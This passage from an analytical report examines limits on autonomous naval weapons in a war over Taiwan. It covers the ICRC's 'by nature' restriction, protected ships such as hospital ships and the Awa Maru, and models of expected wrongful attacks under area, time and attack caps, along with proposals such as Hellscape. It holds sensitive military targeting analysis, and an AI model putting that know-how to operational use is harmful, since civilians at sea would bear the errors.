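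The military objection is that the restriction would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking important targets. An invader may need merchant ships to carry troops, vehicles and fuel, and China's military has practised with civilian ferries. If defenders could use autonomous weapons only against purpose-built landing ships, the invader would have a reason to move its soldiers onto ferries. This would weaken the defence and put more civilian ships and crews in danger.

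Under this restriction, a defender could still attack a ferry full of troops with a weapon whose target a person had selected. If its communications failed, however, its remaining autonomous weapons would have to let the ferries pass. That is a real military loss, but it would occur when the defender was also least able to find out whether a particular ferry was carrying soldiers or families. The case for the restriction is therefore strongest where civilian services may still be running, and weaker where the defender has good reason to believe that all civilian traffic has stopped, though it would then be relying on that belief for the whole patrol.

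The "by nature" criterion also leaves much for the commander to decide. Navies sell ships to one another and build to similar designs, so a neutral country's landing ship may fit the same profile as the enemy's without being a lawful target. Navies also use landing ships to evacuate civilians and deliver aid after disasters, and an attack during such a voyage would cause very different harm even though the ship's construction is the same.

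The ICRC's other proposal would ban weapons triggered by a person's presence and weapons whose target profile represents people. This would not protect a warship's crew, since the profile represents the ship. Small craft are less clear, because a thermal sensor may recognize an inflatable boat mainly by the warm bodies in it. Such a profile comes close to representing people, even if its designers label it a boat profile.

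### What a class cannot express

A ship can belong to the target class and still be protected from attack. The San Remo Manual exempts ships that have surrendered, ships granted safe conduct by agreement, lifeboats, and the hospital ships described earlier. The table shows what a sensor might detect in four situations.

| Situation | Possible signs | Why the signs are unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender | Engines stopped, flag lowered, lights on, crew in boats | A landing ship also stops and launches boats when it puts troops ashore |
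| Disablement | No wake, a fire, a heavy list | A ship that cannot move may still be able to fight |
| Hospital status | White hull, red crosses, known dimensions | Darkness and fog hide markings, and other ships may have similar dimensions |
| Safe conduct | An agreed route, with special lights or markings | The protection comes from an agreement, and the ship itself may look the same as before |

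Damage alone does not protect a warship from attack, but its crew are protected once they are shipwrecked and stop fighting. An autonomous vessel that keeps attacking a burning wreck because its length and outline still match the target class could kill people who have given up. Moyes raises the same concern about soldiers who are out of the fight, whom a human attacker could not lawfully target. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons aimed at people could break the ban on giving "no quarter" (leaving no survivors). A crew trying to surrender to an uncrewed vessel faces a similar danger, since nobody is there to accept. The cap on the number of attacks reduces these risks a little, especially if the software also bars a second attack on the same ship.

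Hospital ships are the easiest of these exceptions to turn into data. Under the Second Geneva Convention of 1949, a state must notify its enemies of a hospital ship's name and description ten days before using it, including its tonnage, length and number of masts and funnels. These details are already close to a profile. The notice period also suits the armed vessel, whose permission ends 112 hours after it leaves port. Any hospital ship that enters service by then should have been on the list more than five days before the vessel sailed. On a 70-day patrol, however, new hospital ships could appear that the vessel had no record of.

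Article 36 is sceptical of handling all such cases with an "unless" clause, under which the vessel attacks ships that fit the profile unless it detects a protected sign. Its usual example is a weapon that shuts down when it detects an ambulance, but many kinds of vehicle can serve as ambulances, and their markings are not always visible. The clause also requires civilians to prove their status, although the law presumes that they are civilian. Once an enemy knows that a red cross stops an attack, it has a reason to paint red crosses on its landing ships, which endangers real hospital ships.

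Moyes allows simpler exceptions. For example, a ship's missile-defence system could stop firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because aircraft are few and radar detects them reliably. But he suggests that commanders should not rely on such safeguards when they estimate civilian harm. A commander following this approach would approve the 72-hour patrol only if it were acceptable without the "unless" clauses, and would then include them anyway.

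Jensen, by contrast, argues that the legal rules on precautions require an attacker to carry out a certain analysis but do not require a human to do it, and that weapons may one day do it as well as people or better. Even if he is right, the machine needs the relevant facts. However good its recognition, an autonomous vessel could not identify a ship under safe conduct unless someone had supplied the terms in a form it could check against its sensor data.

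### The *Awa Maru*

In early 1945, the United States guaranteed safe passage to the Japanese liner *Awa Maru*, which was to carry relief supplies to Allied prisoners in South-East Asia and return home. On the night of 1 April, the American submarine *Queenfish* torpedoed her in the Taiwan Strait. About 2,000 people died, and one survived.

By the usual account, American headquarters had broadcast the route and schedule of the liner *Awa Maru* several times in plain language. The submarine *Queenfish* received these messages, but its captain, Charles Loughlin, did not see them. A later coded order told all submarines to let the liner pass. It gave the dates but no route, and described a ship lit up at night and covered in white crosses. *Queenfish* met the liner in thick fog and tracked her by radar. Loughlin took her for a destroyer because of her speed and small radar echo, and fired without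 seeing her. A court martial later convicted him of negligence in obeying orders.

The exception had reached the submarine, but the version its captain knew about described the liner by her appearance. Her lights and crosses were no use to a crew working from radar in fog. Her route and schedule would have helped, because the crew could have compared the radar contact's position with the liner's expected position at that hour.

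An order for an autonomous vessel should describe every protected ship in terms that each of the vessel's sensors can check, including the ship's expected track with a margin for delay. Like a submarine's moving haven, the track protects a ship only while it keeps close to schedule.

The order could also forbid any attack while fog or darkness prevents the vessel from checking for markings. Such a rule would probably have saved the *Awa Maru*, but it would also prevent the vessel from attacking an invasion fleet that crossed on a foggy night.

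## How much risk remains when the three limits are combined?

Even a well-tested target profile will sometimes match a civilian ship, such as a ferry. The expected number of wrongful engagements therefore depends on how many civilian ships the armed vessel examines before its permission expires. A planner can estimate the number of ships examined from the area and time limits, and it is high for a patrol of several days in fairly busy water.

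### Counting the ships

Suppose that civilian ships have an even density d across the sea, and that each one travels in a straight line in a random direction at speed u. The commander authorizes a box with area A and perimeter L for T hours. About dA civilian ships are inside when the period starts, and others then enter at a rate of duL/π per hour. The total number present at some point is about

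dA + duLT/π.

The π comes from averaging the box's width over all directions of travel. The number of meetings would be the same if the ships stood still and the box moved past them at speed u, sweeping a strip of sea. For the 20-mile square, the strip is 20 nautical miles wide if the square moves parallel to one side and 28 if it moves diagonally. The average is L/π, or about 25.5.

Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many animals live near a camera or microphone. *A generalised random encounter model for estimating animal density* (Lucas, Moorcroft and colleagues, 2015) gives the expected number of encounters as 2r × speed × time × density, where r is the sensor's range. This is the second term of the formula above for a circular box, because a circle's perimeter divided by π is 2r.

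The table assumes one civilian ship per 100 square nautical miles, ten times the density assumed earlier for the open sea. It also assumes a speed of 14 knots, a 1% chance that the software mistakes any given civilian ship for a landing ship, and a vessel that can watch the whole box.

| Box and period | Civilian ships | Expected errors | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-mile square, 1 hour | 7.6 | 0.08 | 7% |
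| 20-mile square, 24 hours | 90 | 0.9 | 59% |
| 20-mile square, 72 hours | 261 | 2.6 | 93% |
| 10-mile square, 24 hours | 44 | 0.4 | 35% |

The last column uses a formula from *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002), which covers flying weapons that search for targets on land. Jacques multiplies the density of objects that could fool the sensor by the chance of a false attack on each, and then by the area searched. If errors are independent, the chance of no false attack is e raised to the negative of that product. His false targets do not move, so his model has no term for new ones entering the area.

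A civilian ship spends an average of only 67 minutes in the 20-mile square, so over a day new arrivals far outnumber the four ships that were there at the start. Shrinking the area therefore reduces the number of ships less than proportionally. The 10-mile square has a quarter of the area but half the perimeter, and about half as many ships pass through it in a day. The number also depends on the area's shape. A strip 40 nautical miles by 10 covers the same area as the 20-mile square, but about 111 ships would pass through it in 24 hours. Shortening the time limit is more effective than shrinking the area, because halving the time roughly halves the number of ships.

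The vessel may not be able to watch the whole square, since the corners are 14 nautical miles from the centre. If it sits at the centre and can classify ships only within 3 nautical miles, it will examine about 20 civilian ships in 24 hours and make about 0.2 errors. But fewer than a quarter of the landing ships that cross the square will come within range.

The assumed density is not extreme. *Maritime Activities Observed Through Open-Access Positioning Data* (Hütten, 2025) used ships' automatic identification broadcasts to count an average of at least 4,000 ships at once in 440,492 square kilometres in and around the Baltic. That is about three per 100 square nautical miles, although the count includes ships in port and at anchor. The most common speed was 11 knots.

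Such counts can also miss ships. The international rules require passenger ships and larger cargo ships to send the broadcasts, so many small craft do not. Hütten also notes repeated reports of crews in the Baltic switching off their transmitters or sending false positions. A commander who relied on broadcasts would probably undercount fishing boats most of all.

### Base rates

If two enemy landing ships are in the square during the 24 hours and the software recognizes each with 90% probability, it will make on average 1.8 correct identifications and 0.9 false ones, so about one identification in three will be false. The share is this high, even though the software misidentifies only about 1% of civilian ships, because there are 45 civilian ships for every landing ship.

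The proportion of identifications that are false depends heavily on the length of the patrol. In the first hour, with both landing ships present, about 4% would be false. Over 72 hours, if no more landing ships arrive, about 59% would be. If the invasion fleet stays in port, every identification would be false, however well the software performed in testing.

In the 1980s Tomahawk simulation, about one hit in ten was on the wrong ship. This is a lower proportion than in the model here, but the density of neutral ships in that simulation is unknown. With a tenth of the civilian traffic, the model here would put the proportion at only 5%.

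### What a cap on attacks changes

The expected number of wrongful attacks equals the expected number of errors only if the vessel can keep attacking. The table shows how a cap on attacks changes the expected number of wrongful attacks when no landing ship comes, which is the worst case for accuracy.

| Period | No cap | Cap of two attacks | Cap of one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
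| 24 hours | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| 72 hours | 2.61 | 1.66 | 0.93 |

Over 24 hours, a cap of two attacks barely helps, because the vessel seldom makes more than two errors. The cap is more useful if the error rate is higher than estimated. If the software mistakes 20% of civilian ships for landing ships, perhaps because nobody tested it on a particular ferry design, an uncapped vessel with enough torpedoes would make about 18 wrongful attacks in a day, compared with two under the cap.

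In a passage from *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* quoted by Gizmodo, the defence analyst Scharre (2016) warns that an autonomous weapon with no cap on the number of attacks could keep attacking the wrong targets "until it exhausts its magazine". The magazine does limit the number of attacks, but its size depends on how many torpedoes fit aboard, and a commander may want a much lower limit.

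A cap also gives the navy a military reason to want few false identifications, because each wrongful attack uses up one of the permitted attacks. The munitions in Jacques's model destroy themselves when they strike, so each has a built-in cap of one, and a false attack ends its search. With a cap of one, the armed vessel faces the same problem. If a single landing ship enters the square at a random moment in a 24-hour patrol, the vessel will still have its attack available about 65% of the time. For a 72-hour patrol, that falls to about 35%.

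### Where the assumptions fail

Real ships do not move in random directions, but this makes little difference if they remain evenly spread. When every ship travels parallel to one side of the square, the number entering is about a fifth lower than with random directions. Lucas and colleagues also simulated animals that stopped, started and turned, and found that this did not affect the accuracy of their density estimates.

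Shipping lanes are more of a problem because they concentrate ships. A lane that carries ten ships an hour through the square will bring 240 in a day, even if the average density of the surrounding sea is low, but if the lane runs just outside the square, there may be almost none. Wildlife surveys have a similar weakness. *Testing the precision and sensitivity of density estimates* reports that the random encounter method still works when animals favour certain directions, but that a camera facing a known animal trail gives biased results. A square placed where landing ships have to pass is probably like that camera, so the commander should count the traffic on that route instead of using a regional average.

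Many civilian ships will avoid a war zone if their crews know about it. If 90% stay away, the expected number of errors over 24 hours falls from 0.9 to 0.09. This is by far the largest reduction available, but the remaining ships are not a random sample and may include ferries evacuating civilians, relief ships and boats with broken radios. If the software mistakes 5% of the remaining ships for landing ships, the expected number of errors rises to about 0.45, half the original figure.

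The assumed error rate of 1% applies to each passage of a ship through the square, but testers may instead report errors per image. Suppose the software examines one image of each ship per minute for the 67 minutes it spends in the square, and each image has an independent 1% chance of a false match. The chance of at least one false match during the passage is then 49%. To keep the risk per passage at 1%, the error rate per image would have to be about 0.015%.

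Successive looks are not independent, however. A wave or a patch of glare may fool the software once. Requiring several matches in a row would remove most of these errors, but it would not protect a ferry that resembles a landing ship in every image. The same ferry may also cross the square six times a day, and the formula counts each crossing separately. The average number of errors stays the same, but a few ships are misidentified repeatedly while most are in no danger.

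Errors are also correlated between vessels. Jacques gives an example with three kinds of false target, which the software mistakes for real ones 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, or 10% on average in his mix. If one munition has mistaken an object for a real target, the chance that a second munition makes the same mistake is 14.5%, because the object probably belongs to one of the more confusing kinds.

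The correlation can be much stronger. Suppose the 1% error rate arises because one civilian ship in 100 has a design that the software always misidentifies as a landing ship. A second vessel with the same software will then confirm all of the first vessel's mistakes. If the errors were independent, it would confirm only one in 100, and requiring two vessels to agree would reduce the error rate to one in 10,000.

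Jacques simulated a rule of this kind, in which a munition could attack only after a second one confirmed the target. The rule raised the chance of mission success from 14% to 38% when false targets were a serious problem. When false targets were rare and the warhead was more lethal, it lowered the chance from 72% to 70%, because the second munition sometimes failed to recognize a real target. These results assume that errors are independent, which Jacques warns is not strictly valid. He recommends that munitions approach from different directions, which would help when errors depend on the viewing angle. A second vessel with a different type of sensor would probably help more.

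Correlated errors also make a weapon's effects harder to foresee, and Boulanin and colleagues treat foreseeable effects as a condition of lawful use. A commander who knows only that the average error rate is 1% cannot foresee much if the software is very dangerous to one local ferry line and harmless to nearly all other ships.

### From one vessel to hundreds

A limit that seems strict for one vessel can allow a group to do a great deal of harm. Suppose a commander launches 300 vessels, each with a 1% chance of making one wrongful attack during its mission. The group will make three wrongful attacks on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 95%. If each vessel is limited to two attacks, the group can still make 600.

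The outcome also depends on whether the vessels share an area. If 100 of them watch the same square and their errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will mistake a given civilian ship for a landing ship. If their errors are identical, only one civilian ship in 100 is at risk, but all 100 vessels may attack it. If the vessels are spread over separate squares, identical errors can endanger ships of one design across a whole region. Scharre warns that a shared fault could make large numbers of autonomous weapons fail at the same time, with potentially catastrophic results.

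A commander who wants no more than ten attacks in total therefore needs a limit on the group. The vessels can keep a common count while they are in contact by short-range radio. But if jamming splits them into two groups, neither group can count the other's attacks, and together they could make up to 20. The safest method is to divide the total before launch. For example, ten of the 300 vessels could each be authorized to make one attack, while the rest only search and report to them. This keeps the total at ten even if every radio fails, but an enemy that destroys the ten armed vessels disarms the whole group.

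Another possibility is a rule that stops all attacks when something looks wrong. Foreign Policy (2018) points out that stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a share whose price moves too quickly, and that battlefields have nothing similar. A group of vessels could stop attacking if their software identified far more landing ships than expected. The example has about 0.9 false identifications a day, so six identifications in an hour would suggest either a fault or the arrival of an invasion fleet. If a fleet had arrived, the rule would stop the vessels from attacking just when they were needed, so an enemy might try to trigger it with decoys.

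### What tighter limits cost in missed targets

In *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005) calculate how many more targets a munition misses when its target profile is stricter. The munition searches for stationary targets on land. The sensor threshold is how closely an object must match the profile before the munition attacks. The calculation assumes a curve that links the share of real targets the munition recognizes to the share of false targets it accepts.

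The table applies their example curve to the 24-hour patrol with 90 civilian ships and two landing ships. At 90% recognition, their sensor accepts considerably more civilian ships than the 1% assumed above.

| Landing ships recognized | Civilian ships accepted | Correct identifications | False identifications | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.3% | 1.8 | 7.4 | 80% |
| 70% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 59% |
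| 50% | 1.0% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 47% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 36% |

The first tightening of the threshold prevents more than five false identifications and loses only 0.4 correct ones. Each further step prevents fewer false identifications for every correct one lost. With this curve, the false share never falls below about 31%, however strict the threshold, because the software rejects real targets almost as fast as false ones. Only a better sensor or fewer civilian ships can reduce it further.

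In Kish and colleagues' first example, limiting errors moderately reduced the munition's chance of attacking its target. Without a limit, the best setting gave a 54% chance of attacking the target and a 32% chance of attacking something else. When they limited the chance of attacking something else to 20%, the chance of attacking the target fell to 48%.

They also let the threshold change during the flight. If the only aim is to hit the target, the best strategy is to become less selective as the mission goes on, until the munition attacks everything it meets at the end. They call this a "go for broke" tactic. It makes sense for a weapon that is worthless once its time runs out, so a time limit can encourage less selective attacks just before it expires. A ceiling on false attacks largely removed this effect. In the two examples where targets were equally likely anywhere, changing the threshold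 improved the chance of an attack by less than 4% over the best constant threshold. A navy would therefore lose little by requiring the profile to stay the same throughout the patrol.

Tighter area and time limits can also reduce the chances to attack the intended target, by an amount that depends on what the commander knows. If a landing ship is equally likely to arrive at any point in the 72 hours, cutting the patrol to 24 hours removes about two-thirds of the expected errors and two-thirds of the chances to attack the landing ship. A smaller area has the same effect if landing ships move as randomly as civilian ones. The limits reduce harm with less military loss only when they exclude places or times in which civilian ships are likely and landing ships are not.

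In the third example from Kish and colleagues, the munition is given its target's rough position but searches far beyond it. With a constant threshold and a 20% ceiling on false attacks, its chance of attacking the target falls from 62% to 6%. Most of the loss comes from searching distant ground where there are many false targets and almost certainly no real one. If the search radius is a fifth as large, their equations give a 54% chance of attacking the target and a 19% chance of a false attack.

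The target in that example does not move. If the target were a landing ship last seen 40 hours earlier, a tighter area limit would mostly reduce the weapon's chance of finding it.

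## How would the limits work in a war over Taiwan?

In an invasion of Taiwan, the landing ships would be much easier to find because they would have to cross a strait about 170 kilometres wide and reach one of a small number of suitable beaches. A defender could therefore choose an area in advance and expect the ships to enter it. Published plans for uncrewed weapons depend on this. They cover other ships that might be in the water in less detail, and most of the plans do not fit a blockade.

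### The Hellscape concept

In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. He hoped to hold up the invasion for a month while other forces arrived. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell 2026), a CNAS report, adapts the idea so that Taiwan could carry it out alone. Pettyjohn and Campbell reason that American forces based elsewhere would need longer-range drones, which cost more, so there would be fewer of them. They offer the concept as a proposal for Taiwan to test and refine.

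Pettyjohn and Campbell expect China to jam satellite navigation and communications heavily, so their four-layer concept doesn't require tracking individual ships. Taiwan's forces would need only the fleet's general position, speed and heading, which balloons, high-altitude drones or small underwater vehicles could report. The weapons would then use their own sensors to find ships.

**From 80 to 40 kilometres offshore**, Taiwan would send attack drones, drone boats, armed underwater vehicles and cruise missiles against the fleet. The boats would follow planned routes and use cameras and radar to find and attack ships inside "designated kill boxes". The weapons would "engage any ship that they encounter", because picking out the valuable ships would require live tracking and long-range communications. According to the paper, the camera-based recognition used in Ukraine probably would not work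 at sea, and the flying drones would probably need a small radar that locks on to any ship.

**From 40 to 5 kilometres**, the large amphibious ships would stop and launch smaller landing craft. Drones and boats would lay dense minefields in their path, and groups of 15 to 20 attack drones would strike the craft as they slowed. Loitering anti-aircraft missiles, which circle while searching for aircraft, would protect the minelaying.

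**In the last 5 kilometres**, landing craft would approach in waves of about 20 and take about ten minutes to reach the shore. Taiwanese troops could see them. An operator would select a craft on a drone's video feed, and the drone would continue towards it even if jamming cut the link.

**On the beach**, drones, missiles, mines and ground vehicles with machine guns would attack the stationary landing craft and the troops.

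The main text sets no time limits for these weapons and does not discuss neutral shipping. The table shows which limits the weapons could support.

| Layer | Area limit | Time limit | Target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–40 km | Usable if the weapon can still work out its position | Hours | Very broad for radar-guided drones; narrower for underwater vehicles that match engine noise |
| 40–5 km | Usable, but someone must record where the mines are | Hours for drones; mines need self-neutralization | Landing craft for drones; a contact mine accepts any hull |
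| Last 5 km | Set by what the operator can see | Minutes | A person picks the target |
| Beach | Fixed by the terrain | Minutes for drones; mines last until they disarm | A person can pick the target; mines cannot tell soldiers from civilians |

Limits set in advance matter most in the outer layer, where no person selects the target and the target class is broadest. The square from the running example, 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres) on each side, would fit there almost exactly.

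Time limits could be much shorter than the example's 72 hours. Pettyjohn and Campbell want attack drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres. At an assumed 100 knots, a drone with that range would run out of fuel in just over an hour and a half. A drone boat at an assumed 25 knots could go straight from Taiwan's west coast to the outer edge of the layer in less than two hours. But Pettyjohn and Campbell want boats with a range of about 750 kilometres, so that they can leave from the east coast and attack from several directions. A boat using its full range would be at sea for about 16 hours. If it navigated only by the aircraft-grade inertial unit described earlier, its estimated position could be off by 16 nautical miles by then, in a layer less than 22 nautical miles deep.

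The underwater vehicles could use a ship counter, a device from naval mines that lets a set number of ships pass before it triggers. The counter is meant to let escorts go by and hit a more valuable ship, but it does not protect civilians. If ships pass in random order and one in ten is civilian, the chance of hitting a civilian ship is one in ten whatever number the counter is set to. The other suggestion, matching a ship's magnetic or acoustic signature, does limit the target class, but it has the weaknesses already described for CAPTOR.

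A limit of a few attacks would conflict with the concept, which depends on volume. The paper estimates that a raid by 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon missiles, without satellite navigation, would damage about ten ships. The drones alone would hit two or three. China has more than 140 major surface warships, so Taiwan would need repeated raids.

Friendly vessels are less of a problem because the proposal calls for drone boats to replace Taiwan's crewed ships in this fight. But Taiwan holds the Penghu islands, which are roughly 50 kilometres off its west coast and so inside the outer layer. Boats supplying or evacuating the islands would need a no-attack sub-area. The loitering anti-aircraft missiles need a similar exception, since they would search for slow aircraft in the same airspace as Taiwan's own minelaying drones.

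### The Aquatic Tiger wargame

*Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) reports on a wargame that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, held over two days in November 2025. The game tested underwater drones with a range of more than 1,000 kilometres, which would stay silent and follow a programmed plan. Such drones are still in development, so the organizers made assumptions about what they would be able to do in a few years. Albacore, which develops autonomous underwater vehicles, provided money and technical input, but its staff did not help write the report.

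The players were former officials and officers, scholars and industry experts. One team played the United States and another played China, while a control team ran the game and decided the results. China began with a quarantine, in which it tried to route all of Taiwan's cargo through mainland ports for inspection. In the second turn it declared a blockade and struck Taiwanese bases. By the third, the two sides were fighting over access to the island.

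The drones did badly in the Taiwan Strait. The control team judged that China could use the narrow, shallow water to destroy them faster than replacements could enter from either end. The drones did better in the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, where groups of them sank Chinese surface vessels trying to pass through. The participants concluded that it would be better to launch underwater vehicles for the Taiwan Strait from Taiwan's west coast, which agrees with the Hellscape concept. These results are the judgements of experienced referees in a single game, and nobody has measured the loss rates.

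The game's technical review raises doubts about whether such a drone could limit its attacks to a target class. The drone's mast would rise only about a metre above the water, and swells of one to two metres are common. Beyond a few nautical miles, it would struggle to judge a ship's range, heading or identity. Its battery would also allow only a short high-speed run, so it would have to attack from close by. If it waited for a better look, a fast ship could escape.

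The players did not work out how commanders would authorize individual autonomous attacks. Garlauskas notes that existing Pentagon restrictions might be hard to satisfy without contact between the drone and someone with authority to release its weapon. He adds that international law can require limits on where such weapons operate and notice to third parties. The sinkings in the Luzon Strait therefore suggest that the drones might be militarily useful there, but the game did not establish that a commander would have been allowed to order the attacks.

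An attack by a drone out of contact could lead to escalation even if it hit a warship, as an event in the second turn shows. A Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard vessel and soon after exploded, apparently hit by a torpedo or an underwater drone. The Chinese team escalated, assuming that the United States was involved. A government whose drones were out of contact might not know whether one had fired, so it could neither admit the attack nor credibly deny it.

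### A mobile minefield

Clark and Patt of the Hudson Institute proposed in 2024 that the United States build a separate uncrewed force for a war over Taiwan. Short-range drones in the air, on the surface and under water would act as a "mobile minefield" in narrow kill boxes along the coast. They would damage and slow the invasion fleet and make its escorts switch on their defences, which would make the escorts easier for American long-range missiles to find. The drones would need no human intervention "beyond programming their rules of engagement". *Use "Hedge Forces" to Break the Pentagon's Force-Structure Death Spiral* compares the cost of the whole force to that of two of the Navy's planned new destroyers.

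Clark and Patt argue that existing automation can already find slow-moving transports and warships in a confined area. Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, published in January 2025, puts fully autonomous weapons for Taiwan's defence at least five years away. They disagree partly because the Belfer researchers expect the weapons to interpret the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement by themselves, using advanced AI models, while Clark and Patt need only a weapon that can find a large ship in a small area. That simpler weapon is enough only if the area contains nothing except lawful targets, so the case for using it now depends on how sure the commander is that no other ships are there.

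Calling the force a minefield also obscures the fact that its drones, unlike moored mines, can move to close a gap the enemy has cleared. This mobility makes the force more useful, but a published danger area would have to cover everywhere the drones might go.

The Aquatic Tiger participants discussed a wider version, in which underwater drones would block Chinese ports from a distance and disable or sink merchant ships that supported the war effort. They thought this might use the drones more efficiently than attacking warships close to China. But an underwater drone cannot check the cargo or orders that would make a merchant ship a lawful target. The United States would have to choose the ships individually or accept a much higher risk of wrongful attacks.

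### What the Black Sea shows

Ukraine's drone boats are the best evidence that small uncrewed craft can defeat a larger navy. Reichardt's *Towards a Layered Denial Strategy* cites a count of 21 successful hits on Russian ships, with ten sunk. The attacks pushed the Russian fleet back to Novorossiysk, 362 miles from Odesa. At an assumed 25 knots, a boat would take more than 12 hours to cover that distance. Taiwan's boats would have a much shorter trip, but they would meet a larger and more modern fleet.

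The war in Ukraine is weaker evidence about limits set in advance. According to Clark, operators probably steered the Magura boats by video during the final attack, so a person could tell a warship from a grain carrier. This mattered because Ukraine was trying to keep its own trade routes open in the same sea. Reichardt reports that early boats lost their connections and that later ones had automatic targeting, which resisted jamming better. He does not explain whether the software chose the ship or only tracked one that an operator had chosen, so it is unclear whether these boats were autonomous weapons.

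He also does not describe what the boats did when they lost contact. The drone that exploded in the port of Constanța after jamming drove it off course is one example of what can happen. Reichardt mentions another boat that turned up near the Turkish coast, about 900 miles from Odesa. The Black Sea is about 730 miles long, so that cannot be a straight-line distance. The figure may describe the boat's route, or it may be wrong.

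### Whose ships are in the strait?

Goods worth more than $2.4 trillion passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2024, according to CSIS's *Troubled Straits*. That figure measures the value of the cargo, but a planner would need the number of ships. Many shipowners would probably keep their ships away once an invasion began, but mines have to be in place before the invasion fleet arrives. Pettyjohn and Campbell want Taiwan to decide on mining early, which could mean laying mines while merchant ships are still passing. Mines that stay switched off until someone arms them would reduce the risk to those ships, but the arming signal might have to get through Chinese jamming.

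Fishing boats are harder to classify. China's maritime militia uses them for surveillance and harassment, and Taipei Times (2025) reports that CSIS analysts tracked 315 Chinese-flagged fishing vessels to separate militia boats from genuine fishing boats. According to CSIS's *Signals in the Swarm*, the analysts looked for boats that spent a long time in military exercise zones without fishing, and for boats that switched off their tracking signals or changed their identifiers there. They describe these boats only as likely to be working for the state.

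An autonomous vessel could not repeat that analysis. It may see a fishing boat for the first time minutes before deciding whether to attack, with no record of where the boat has been. A switched-off transmitter would not rule out a genuine fishing boat, since its crew might turn it off in a war to avoid being noticed. Disguise is a further problem, which *Silent Shadows* (O'Neil and Shats, 2026) examines in both the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. According to The Strategist, an Australian policy site, China can also use sand dredgers and cargo ships with unclear ownership in this way.

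In an invasion, Pettyjohn and Campbell expect militia boats to carry radar reflectors and false heat sources to draw fire away from the landing ships. A boat used this way would probably be a lawful target, but a fishing boat caught in the same water would not be, and a radar seeker that accepts any ship would not distinguish between them. A minimum size in the target profile would spare most small boats, but a good reflector can make a small boat look large on radar. Requiring a second sensor to confirm the size would protect fishing crews and stop Taiwan from wasting weapons on decoys.

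Civilian transports are the other large group. By one estimate that Pettyjohn and Campbell cite, China's navy can land about 19,000 troops in one trip, compared with the 156,115 that the Allies landed on the first day in Normandy. China therefore plans to requisition merchant ships to carry more troops and supplies. The military objection to the ICRC's "by nature" restriction is that autonomous weapons could not attack these ships.

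The order of events weakens that objection. Pettyjohn and Campbell point out that the merchant ships would be easy targets, so they cannot safely unload until Chinese troops hold a beachhead. The first waves would consist mainly of purpose-built landing ships and craft, which an autonomous weapon may be able to recognize. Ferries would come later, to beaches that Taiwanese troops might still be able to watch, so a person could choose which ferries to target. A commander could therefore leave ferries out of the autonomous weapons' target class and still plan to attack them. This plan would fail if China drove the defenders out of sight of the landing area or sent ferries with the first wave.

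Foreign warships also use the strait. ASPI's *Countries that challenge China’s excessive claims in the Taiwan Strait* describes a growing number of navies sending ships through, with Chinese vessels following them closely. A target profile for "warships" would fit both the foreign ships and the Chinese ones. Attacking a neutral state's ship could bring another country into the war, and attacking an ally's would sink a ship that could have helped the defender. A profile for landing ships is safer, since the ships that make these transits are usually frigates and destroyers.

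### Invasion, blockade and quarantine

In a quarantine, China's coast guard would inspect ships bound for Taiwan and present this as customs enforcement. In a blockade, its navy would stop traffic by force. In either case, the landing ships described in the example's order might never leave port, and some of the merchant ships in the area would be carrying food and fuel to Taiwan.

The effect on the arithmetic is large. A strip of the outer layer 100 kilometres long and 40 deep covers about 1,170 square nautical miles. At the density assumed for the exposure model, it would contain about 12 civilian ships. The example below assumes that a weapon attacks the first ship it meets and is equally likely to meet any ship in the strip. The numbers of Chinese ships are invented.

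| Situation | Chinese military ships | Civilian ships | Chance that the weapon attacks a civilian ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion, after 90% of civilian traffic has left | 200 | 1.2 | 0.6% |
| Invasion, with ordinary traffic | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| Blockade, with ordinary traffic | 10 | 12 | 55% |

The weapon and the area are the same in every row. A commander might accept the risk in the top row if there were good evidence that the civilian ships had gone. In the bottom row, the weapon sinks more civilian ships than enemy ones, and letting it attack any ship it meets would be hard to reconcile with the rule of distinction. A narrower target profile would help, but the blockading warships might be frigates and destroyers about the same size as some of the merchant ships around them.

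This kind of weapon is even less suited to a quarantine. The Chinese vessels would be mostly coast guard ships, and there might not yet be an armed conflict, in which case the rules that permit attacks on military objectives would not apply. Many such ships already operate near Taiwan. Taiwan's coast guard detected a record 244 Chinese government ships around the main island in July 2026, compared with 58 a year earlier, and Taipei Times (2026) reports that about 60% were from China's coast guard.

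The planners largely accept this restriction. The Hudson Institute report that proposes the mobile minefield designs the force for an invasion at short notice and treats a blockade as a separate contingency. The Belfer Center researchers expect American leaders to limit autonomous systems in a blockade to tasks such as gathering intelligence and laying smart mines, because of the risk of escalation and the difficulty of understanding how the AI models reach their decisions. They also consider a blockade China's most likely strategy, and therefore more likely than the invasion to which advance limits are best suited.

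A conflict could also change while weapons are out of contact. In Aquatic Tiger, China went from a quarantine to a blockade and air strikes within a single turn. The opposite change is more dangerous for shipping. If China called off a landing and fell back on a blockade, merchant ships might return to waters where weapons were still authorized to attack anything they met. Drones with an hour and a half of fuel would pose little danger, but underwater vehicles and mines could last much longer. These longer-lasting weapons would need a fixed expiry based on the expected length of the crossing, even if some disarmed before a delayed fleet arrived.

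### The Philippine Sea

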